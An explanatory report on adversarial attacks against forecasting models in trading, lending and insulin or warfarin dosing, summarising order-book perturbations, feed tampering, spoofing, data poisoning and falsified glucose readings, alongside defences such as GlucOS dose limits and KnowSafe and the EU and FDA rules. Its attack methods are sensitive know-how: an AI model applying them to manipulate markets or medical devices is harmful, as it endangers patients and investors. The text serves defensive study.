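Banks, insurers and trading firms all use models that predict numbers. The Bank of England reported in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that trading firms in busy markets use decision trees and similar methods to improve the predictions behind their strategies. Insurers widely use AI models to help set premiums. Some lenders use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, to score applications, set loan prices and estimate how much money to put aside for bad loans. But the Bank considered AI in credit risk to be at an early stage overall, and it saw no sign that autonomous trading models were widely used. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found in 2025 that AI had become increasingly common in algorithmic trading.

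In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 UK firms, of which 86 percent used AI. The figure was 75 percent in 2024, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed since then, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Generative AI made up 56 percent of the reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 86 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the use of price or loan models. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), is more useful here. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32 percent of uses, but it can predict either numbers or labels. Because the survey grouped systems by business area and model type, not by output, it is hard to tell how many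 firms use regression models to forecast volatility or to price derivatives, the task of the backdoored option-pricing network described earlier.

### Why an order differs from a meter reading

An attacker has to tamper with a meter or its data to falsify a reading, but can change a trading model's input just by placing orders, because trading models read the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell. Each order is a real offer, though, and somebody may accept it.

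Suppose the book for a share contains offers to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and to sell 1,000 at $9.02. One way to summarize it is the size-weighted average price, which multiplies each price p by the number of shares s on offer there:

$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here it is $9.01. If an attacker offers another 1,000 shares at $9.02, it rises to about $9.013. The order is worth $9,020 but costs nothing if nobody accepts it. If somebody does, and the price then rises to $9.10, the attacker has lost $80. Other traders may see the extra supply and lower their own offers, which changes both the model's next input and the price it has to predict.

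### Attacking through orders

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that take this average as input. They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, with a snapshot every hundredth of a second. Each model took one minute of data (6,000 values) and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about level over the next ten seconds, so its output was a label rather than a price. The models were right 34 to 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

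The attacker could add whole shares at the ten best buying and selling prices. In the first test, the attacker knew the model, the whole minute of data and the correct answer. A neural network's accuracy on Ford fell from 36.6 to 7.2 percent. Successful attacks needed orders worth about $24,000 on average, or 0.4 percent of the shares in the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million reduced the network's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer changed hands, so the attacker could not adjust the average as finely.

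A real attacker does not know the next minute's orders, so Goldblum and colleagues also built a universal perturbation, a fixed sequence of orders computed from past data and meant to push the prediction towards a chosen label whenever the attacker uses it. They computed one on the Ford network, with orders equal to 0.8 percent of the book. It changed 36 percent of that network's correct predictions to the chosen label, compared with 40 percent for an LSTM and 12 percent for a linear model. However, the models were correct only about a third of the time before the attack, and the test did not include random orders for comparison.

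To make a model predict a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Sell orders raise the size-weighted average, as in the example above, so the sequence seems to end with a rise. One explanation from Goldblum and colleagues is that the models have learned that sudden peaks and dips tend to reverse. This fits the sequence better than their other explanation, that the attack fakes downward momentum.

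The average attack cost less than $1, excluding transaction fees. The average is low partly because gains and losses on filled orders cancel out, so a single attack could cost far more. The simulation removes the attacker's orders once a trade occurs at their price, but assumes no other trader reacts to them.

### Attacking through the data

An attacker can fool a trading program without placing any orders by falsifying the data sent to it. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) considered a dishonest broker, a hacked broker and a hacker who intercepts one trader's feed. They attacked three neural networks that used 25 minutes of share prices to predict whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. These models also output a label, and their predictions were right about two thirds of the time.

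The attack was again a universal perturbation. Nehemya and colleagues computed it from 120 samples taken on three days in January 2018, then tested it on the following six weeks. It changed prices by about 0.02 percent, or 3.6 cents for a $141 share, and on average more than 92 percent of predictions were "increase". About half the predictions would have been "increase" anyway, because the test data contained equal numbers of rises and falls. In a larger test, the attack seems to have changed about 40 percent of predictions, while random changes of the same size changed about 16 percent.

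A change of 0.02 percent is tiny relative to the price, but much larger relative to the price movements the models use. A share that typically moves 1 percent in a day moves only about 0.1 percent in five minutes, so the change is about a fifth of a typical five-minute movement. The attack worked least well in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply.

Nehemya and colleagues also tested defences, but unrealistically assumed that the defender knew the exact perturbation. Even so, one detector missed the altered data, and another raised too many false alarms. Retraining the models with 40 percent attacked samples reduced the share of "increase" predictions under attack from over 90 to about 70 percent, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70 to just under 60 percent. Comparing prices from several brokers is simpler, though it costs more and can produce mismatches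 when the brokers' clocks differ.

Only the most recent of the three studies attacks a true price forecast. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, used N-HiTS, a neural network that reads 100 days of prices and predicts the next 20. It learned from 360 companies in the S&P 500 index. The attacker knows the model and wants to change the slope of the forecast, since a buyer may care more about whether a share is rising than about its exact price. The attack minimizes

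$$\text{loss}=c\,e^{-t\,d\,m}$$

where m is the forecast's slope, t is +1 for an upward attack and −1 for a downward one, and c and d are positive constants. A steeper slope in the desired direction lowers the loss. One version measures the slope between the first and last predicted values, and another uses the line of best fit through all of them.

The first version changed prices by up to 2 percent of each share's median price and doubled the average slope from 0.034 to 0.068. Over the 200 days in the test, that raises the predicted gain from about $6.70 to about $13.50. The mean absolute error rose only from 2.15 to 2.26. The BIM attack, which maximizes error, raised it to 3.38 but hardly changed the slope. A trader who monitored only the size of the errors could therefore miss the slope attack.

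However, Luszczynski made the 200-day curve by averaging overlapping 20-day forecasts, so it isn't a forecast that any investor would see. The attacker could also alter the whole 300-day price history behind those forecasts. A neural network trained to spot the altered histories was right 52 to 56 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. But daily closing prices of large companies are public, so a simple comparison with a second source should reveal changes of up to 2 percent.

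| | Goldblum and colleagues | Nehemya and colleagues | Luszczynski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Up, level or down | Up or down | 20 daily prices |
| What the attacker changes | Orders on the exchange | Prices in the broker's feed | The stored price history |
| Size of the change | About 1% of the book (universal attack) | About 0.02% of the price | Up to 2% of the median price |
| Trading costs counted? | Partly, without fees | No | No |
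| Market response counted? | No | No | No |

None of the three studies measures whether the attacker would profit. The attack on probabilistic forecasters described earlier made a simulated trading strategy lose money, but the attacker wouldn't necessarily gain from that loss.

### Spoofing needs no gradient

Traders were deceiving each other's programs long before researchers computed universal perturbations. One method is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel in order to create a false impression of supply or demand. The United States banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

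Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person a jury convicted under the ban. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). In 2011 Coscia used a program that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. When he wanted to buy, the large sell orders made a fall in price look likely, so other traders lowered their prices and filled his small order. The program cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second, then did the same in reverse to sell at a higher price. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks and received a three-year prison sentence.

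No human could have responded to orders that disappeared so quickly, so Coscia must mostly have fooled other programs. He didn't need to know how they worked. An attacker can also move prices with false news, without knowing anything about the models. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost $136 billion in value.

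Optimization might make manipulative orders easier to hide. Coscia's cancellations left an obvious pattern in the exchange's records, whereas the orders in the universal attack by Goldblum and colleagues made up only about 1 percent of the book. But their simulated attacker never cancels an order, and so risks having it accepted. A real attacker who cancelled the orders to avoid this risk would be spoofing, even if an algorithm had chosen their size.

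### Would an attack pay, and would it spread?

To profit from a changed prediction, an attacker needs the trading program to act on it, the program's trades to move the price, and their own trades to be well timed. If the best buying and selling prices for Ford shares are one cent apart, buying 10,000 shares and selling them again costs $100 before fees, so the price has to move by more than a cent before the attacker earns anything. Other traders who think the price has moved for no good reason will trade against the move. The attacker also doesn't know which models are running or when their owners will retrain them.

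Evidence is mixed on whether one attack could fool many firms at once. In tests by Nehemya and colleagues, perturbations built on one network worked on the other two at least 93 percent of the time. But all three networks used the same inputs and training data and shared some of their code, which is close to the best case for the attacker. Su and colleagues found that ordinary FGSM perturbations built on one forecaster had almost no effect on others.

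Firms share suppliers. Outside companies provided 39 percent of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey and 53 percent of those that firms considered most important, but these figures cover all AI, including chatbots and coding tools. Shared data may matter more for price models. In the 2024 survey, the three largest data providers accounted for 33 percent of all the data providers that firms named, up from 25 percent in 2022. An attacker inside such a provider could reach many customers without placing an order.

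Competition therefore probably makes precise attacks through trading orders unprofitable in most cases, while tampering with a shared data source is a more serious risk. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents that worsen a crisis by acting alike, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Such simulations could include the market response that the attack papers leave out.

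Competition protects lenders less, because mispriced loans may go unnoticed until borrowers stop paying. A lender's expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the loan it would lose times the amount lent. With a 3 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss, the expected loss on a £10,000 loan is £120. If a model puts the chance of default at 2 percent, the figure falls to £80. Over 100,000 such loans, the lender would underestimate its expected losses by £4 million.

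In its 2025 report, the Bank of England warns that many lenders could make the same mistake if they relied on the same open-source components or data libraries. It also mentions poisoned training data as a possible attack. The Bank presents both as future risks and gives no example of a lender that has suffered such an attack. The experiments on loan interest rates described earlier show that poisoning can work, at least when the attacker controls enough of the records.

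### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorized outsiders to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical test, such as a maximum change in a loan rate when an input changes slightly.

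The Act's Annex III classes two financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Annex III would probably cover a model that sets a person's loan rate from an estimate of default risk. It doesn't include share trading, derivatives pricing, car insurance or lending to companies.

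These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported.

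## Healthcare: glucose forecasts and drug doses

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system reads a glucose sensor under the skin, calculates a dose and sends it to a pump without waiting for a doctor. Commercial systems include Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ, and some patients run open-source software such as OpenAPS.

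Some of these systems predict glucose with linear regression or with model predictive control, which chooses the dose with the best predicted result. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of these systems used a deep neural network in 2024, because it is hard to check how such a network reaches its answer and a wrong dose can kill.

Other products suggest a dose and leave the decision to a person. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by late 2022. One of them, d-Nav, predicts insulin doses, and the paper lists its method as neural networks. The glucose and warfarin models in the attack studies below are research models trained on public data, so no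 patient's treatment depended on them.

### From sensor reading to dose

The sensor sends a new reading every five minutes. The controller estimates how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, predicts where glucose is heading and sets the pump's rate. It has to use a prediction because injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully.

The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Suppose a controller aims for 120 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The table shows two forecasting errors of the same size.

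| Glucose without more insulin | Forecast | Dose | Glucose after the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 180 | 1.2 units | 60 |
| 180 | 120 | None | 180 |

The second patient is still at the top of the target range, and the controller can add insulin after a later reading. The first is below the range, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the patient has to notice the low glucose and eat sugar. Severe low glucose can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness and can kill within hours. Too little insulin can also kill, but usually over days.

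### Falsified glucose readings

To cause an insulin overdose, an attacker has to make the glucose forecast too high. In their 2024 test, Elnawawy and colleagues assumed the attacker could change the sensor readings on their way to the patient's phone, and could see but not change the patient's meals and insulin doses. They also assumed the attacker did not know the forecaster's structure or training data. However, the search for false readings ranked candidates by their effect on the model, so in practice the attacker would need to query the model or have a good copy of it.

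Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a public LSTM model because the makers of commercial products keep their algorithms secret. They attacked one version for each of six patients and one trained on all six. Each patient had about eight weeks of readings. On correct readings, the models' average RMSE was about 18 mg/dL.

Glucose counted as high above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. An attack succeeded if it turned a normal or low result into a high one. The table gives the success rates for the patients who were hardest and easiest to attack.

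| Change in the result | Patient | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to high | 2 (hardest) | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal to high | 5 (easiest) | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low to high | 3 (hardest) | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low to high | 5 (easiest) | 100% | 100% |

Moving a forecast from below 70 to above 180 mg/dL takes a shift of at least 110 mg/dL, about six times the model's usual error.

The changes to the readings were large too. Every false reading had to be in the high range, so a true value of 60 became at least 125 for a fasting patient and at least 180 after a meal. Any reasonable forecaster would predict high glucose from readings that were already high. The test therefore shows how much the system depends on its sensor, but gives little evidence of any weakness specific to neural networks. A comparison with a constant false reading of 200, for example, would have shown whether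 searching for the best false values made the attack more effective.

Elnawawy and colleagues warn of fatal overdoses, but they measured only the forecasts. They did not calculate the resulting insulin doses or simulate the patients' response.

### Training a detector on steadier patients

The differences between patients led to a follow-up, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*. They added six more patients and asked whose data a detector of false readings should learn from. To rank the patients, they gave every attacked forecast a risk score:

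$$R_t=S\,(y_t-y'_t)^2$$

Here y is the forecast from the true readings, y′ is the forecast under attack, and S is a weight for the type of mistake. Calling low glucose high gets a weight of 64, calling normal glucose high gets 32, and calling high glucose low gets 8. For example, an attack that moves a forecast from 90 to 210 scores 32 × 120², or 460,800, and one that moves it from 60 to 210 scores 64 × 150², or 1,440,000.

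They then grouped patients whose scores followed similar patterns over time. Three of the 12 patients formed the less vulnerable group. Two of these three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their own subsets, which may explain why their data help a detector. If a patient's glucose is often high, a detector trained on that patient learns to treat high readings as ordinary and may miss a false one.

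The table shows the detectors' results after training on these three patients instead of all 12. Recall is the share of false readings that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class support vector machine | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN (neural network) | None, already 100% | About the same |

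The changes are relative, so a 27.5 percent increase would raise a recall of 60 percent to 76.5 percent. For the first two detectors, training on the three less vulnerable patients also gave higher recall than training on random groups of three, so the smaller training set alone doesn't explain the gain. MAD-GAN caught every false reading with either training set, which suggests that the choice of detector matters at least as much as the choice of patients.

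The ranking is less certain. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to medical specialists. Patient 3, the hardest to push from low to high in 2024, ended up in the more vulnerable group. The researchers also used the same attack method to choose the patients and to test the detectors, so another attack might favour different patients.

A detector trained on steady patients could also raise more false alarms for people whose glucose swings widely. Elnawawy and colleagues consider false alarms less dangerous than missed attacks. They are probably right about a single alarm, but a system that keeps rejecting true high readings would leave the patient with too little insulin.

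### Poisoned warfarin doses

In 2018 Jagielski and colleagues tried their poisoning attack, described earlier, on a model that predicts a patient's weekly dose of warfarin from information such as age, genes and other medicines. They added about 100 false records to fewer than 500 genuine ones.

The table shows how much the predicted doses changed when 20 percent of the training data was false. LASSO is a linear model similar to ridge regression.

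| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least, LASSO | Dose changed by at least, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

With 8 percent false data, half of the patients' predicted doses still changed by at least 75 percent. (The paper's introduction calls some of these figures averages, but its table gives the thresholds shown here.)

The experiment used only a data set, so no patient received a changed dose. Many of the errors would be easy to notice. For a patient on the median dose of 30 milligrams a week, an increase of 139 percent gives about 72 milligrams, while the clean model's doses were 52.5 milligrams or less for nine patients in ten. A decrease of 139 percent would give a negative dose. Doctors test how quickly a warfarin patient's blood clots and adjust the dose, so they could catch a bad one. A person has much less time to step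 in when an insulin pump acts every five minutes.

### Limiting what a forecast can do

Venugopalan and colleagues designed GlucOS, an insulin delivery system, on the assumption that its forecasting model might be malicious. Their design relies on the idea that all correct dosing methods deliver about the same total insulin over a long enough period, because the total depends mainly on what the patient eats. A good forecast changes when the insulin arrives but has little effect on the total, so a model whose doses keep exceeding those of a simple method is probably wrong.

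GlucOS therefore runs two models. The simple one calculates a dose from the current glucose reading and the insulin still active, while the predictive one can be any neural network. Every five minutes, GlucOS adds up the differences between their doses over the past three hours. The predictive model's total can exceed the simple model's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a patient needs even without eating. If the predictive model's next dose would exceed that limit, GlucOS reduces the dose to fit.

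For a patient who needs one unit of background insulin an hour, the limit is three units. If a malicious model's dose rate is ten units an hour and the simple model's is one, the excess grows by nine units an hour and reaches the limit after 20 minutes. The three extra units could still push glucose too low for a while, but the body keeps releasing glucose, which uses up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

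Venugopalan and colleagues tested this on 21 virtual patients by multiplying a good model's doses by ten.

| Dosing method | Average time between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Simple model alone | 82.5% |
| Good predictive model, no limit | 88.4% |
| Good predictive model, with limit | 86.8% |
| Tenfold doses, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold doses, with limit | 78.2% |

Under attack without the dose limit, every virtual patient's glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL for the whole simulation, which would have been fatal. With the limit, the average time in the target range stayed above the recommended 70 percent. When the model wasn't under attack, the limit reduced that average by only 1.6 percentage points. The average under attack doesn't separate low glucose from high, so it doesn't show whether GlucOS met its goal of keeping patients low less than 4 percent of the time. Venugopalan and colleagues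 tested only extreme attacks, and a subtler one could keep the dose just inside the limit.

GlucOS also compares the patient's glucose with the expected effect of the insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, GlucOS stops the pump, and after two hours it hands control to the patient. In 90 days of use by one person, this check was active 9 percent of the time but never for more than 65 minutes at a time. Exercise caused all the longer episodes in the one week the researchers examined closely.

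Only that person used the full system. In a week with the predictive model, he spent 97.2 percent of the time in range, compared with 96.3 percent before. Six students used only the alerts that predict low glucose. Over two months, their time below 70 fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. These trials show that people can tolerate the safeguards, but none of them included an attack on the system.

### Adding medical rules to the forecast

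KnowSafe takes the other route and tries to improve the forecast and the response to it. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, train a neural network on glucose data and on medical rules at the same time:

$$L=\eta\,L_{\text{data}}+(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{rules}}$$

The first part measures forecasting error, the second penalizes impossible forecasts, and η sets the balance between them. One rule allows glucose to fall by at most 5 mg/dL or rise by at most 3 mg/dL in five minutes. If the network predicts a jump from 120 to 130, the nearest allowed value is 123, so the penalty depends on the difference of 7.

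KnowSafe forecasts glucose 30 minutes and two hours ahead. If either forecast is outside the range 70 to 180, it plans a gradual path back to between 120 and 150, and a second network turns that path into doses. This network also learns from rules, such as stopping the insulin if glucose is below target and falling while a large and growing amount of insulin is active.

Zhou and colleagues simulated 17,640 nights with 20 virtual patients. The attacks froze or shifted the controller's glucose values, or changed its doses. Glucose left the safe range on 6,545 of the nights. They then repeated those nights with each safeguard.

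| Safeguard | Dangerous nights prevented | Nights below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 0 |
| Single network that replaces suspicious doses | 85.4% | 39 |
| Similar networks to KnowSafe's, without rules | 52.7% | 66 |
| Rules alone | 50.9% | 370 |
| Equations for the patient's body | 21.1% | 716 |

The single network came fairly close to KnowSafe, but it raised false alarms on 97 percent of harmless nights and made 21 percent of them dangerous. KnowSafe raised false alarms on 5.4 percent and caused no new danger.

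The simulated patients didn't eat or exercise during the night. Daytime use would be a harder test, because glucose can rise faster after a meal than the rule allows. Zhou and colleagues also report that KnowSafe stopped every attack by someone who knew how it worked. That result is less surprising given that this attacker paused whenever an action would have set off the alarm.

### A dose limit or a better forecast?

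A dose limit works even if no one predicted the attack. GlucOS would restrict backdoored, poisoned and badly trained models in the same way. A more robust forecast offers no such guarantee, but it can prevent smaller errors that a limit lets through. In the warfarin example, a cap of 52.5 milligrams would block a dose of 72 but allow one of 50 for a patient who needs 30. It would also block correct doses for the 10% of patients who need the most.

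For a pump that doses insulin automatically, the limit should come first, because it had little downside in the tests and prevented the worst outcome. But neither system was designed for false sensor readings, the attack that Elnawawy and colleagues tested. If a false reading makes glucose of 120 look like 180, both GlucOS models receive 180 and may request similar extra insulin, which leaves little disagreement between them for the limit to act on.

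Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test with falsified sensor readings, adding a general anomaly detector and rebuilding the readings from earlier, trusted data. The success rate fell only from 92.8 to 88.7 percent, but the share of nights with glucose below 70 rose from 0.7 to 3.5 percent, so low glucose, the more dangerous error, made up a larger share of the failures.

An independent measurement, such as a finger-prick blood test, would help more. Many patients already use these tests, and under the 2024 attack's assumptions, the attacker can't change them. A system could prompt the patient for one before an unusually large dose, although this would be a nuisance and wouldn't help a sleeping patient.

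### What the US regulator asks for

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, recommends what manufacturers should do and document before they sell a device. It covers threat modelling (working out how someone might attack the device), security testing, third-party software and the logging of security events. It treats a device as part of a system that includes other devices, hospital networks and update servers. This matters for insulin delivery, where the sensor, phone and pump may come from different companies. In 2024 Elnawawy and colleagues found that manufacturers rarely considered the security of connected devices made by others.

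The guidance isn't binding, but it also explains the binding requirements in Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. These apply to "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers need security plans, processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and a list of the software components in each device.

A separate draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dates from January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber. Manufacturers already face questions about attacks on their models, however. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in such questions, including some about data poisoning. (Both firms advise manufacturers, so they have a commercial interest in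 the subject.)

As of early 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a blood glucose management system. Zhou and colleagues count 92 FDA recalls, more than 14 vulnerability reports and 2.73 million reports of adverse events for artificial pancreas systems over about a decade. Those figures show that devices fail and have security holes, but not that anyone has attacked a forecast. FDA describes real attacks of other kinds, such as the ransomware that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere in 2020.
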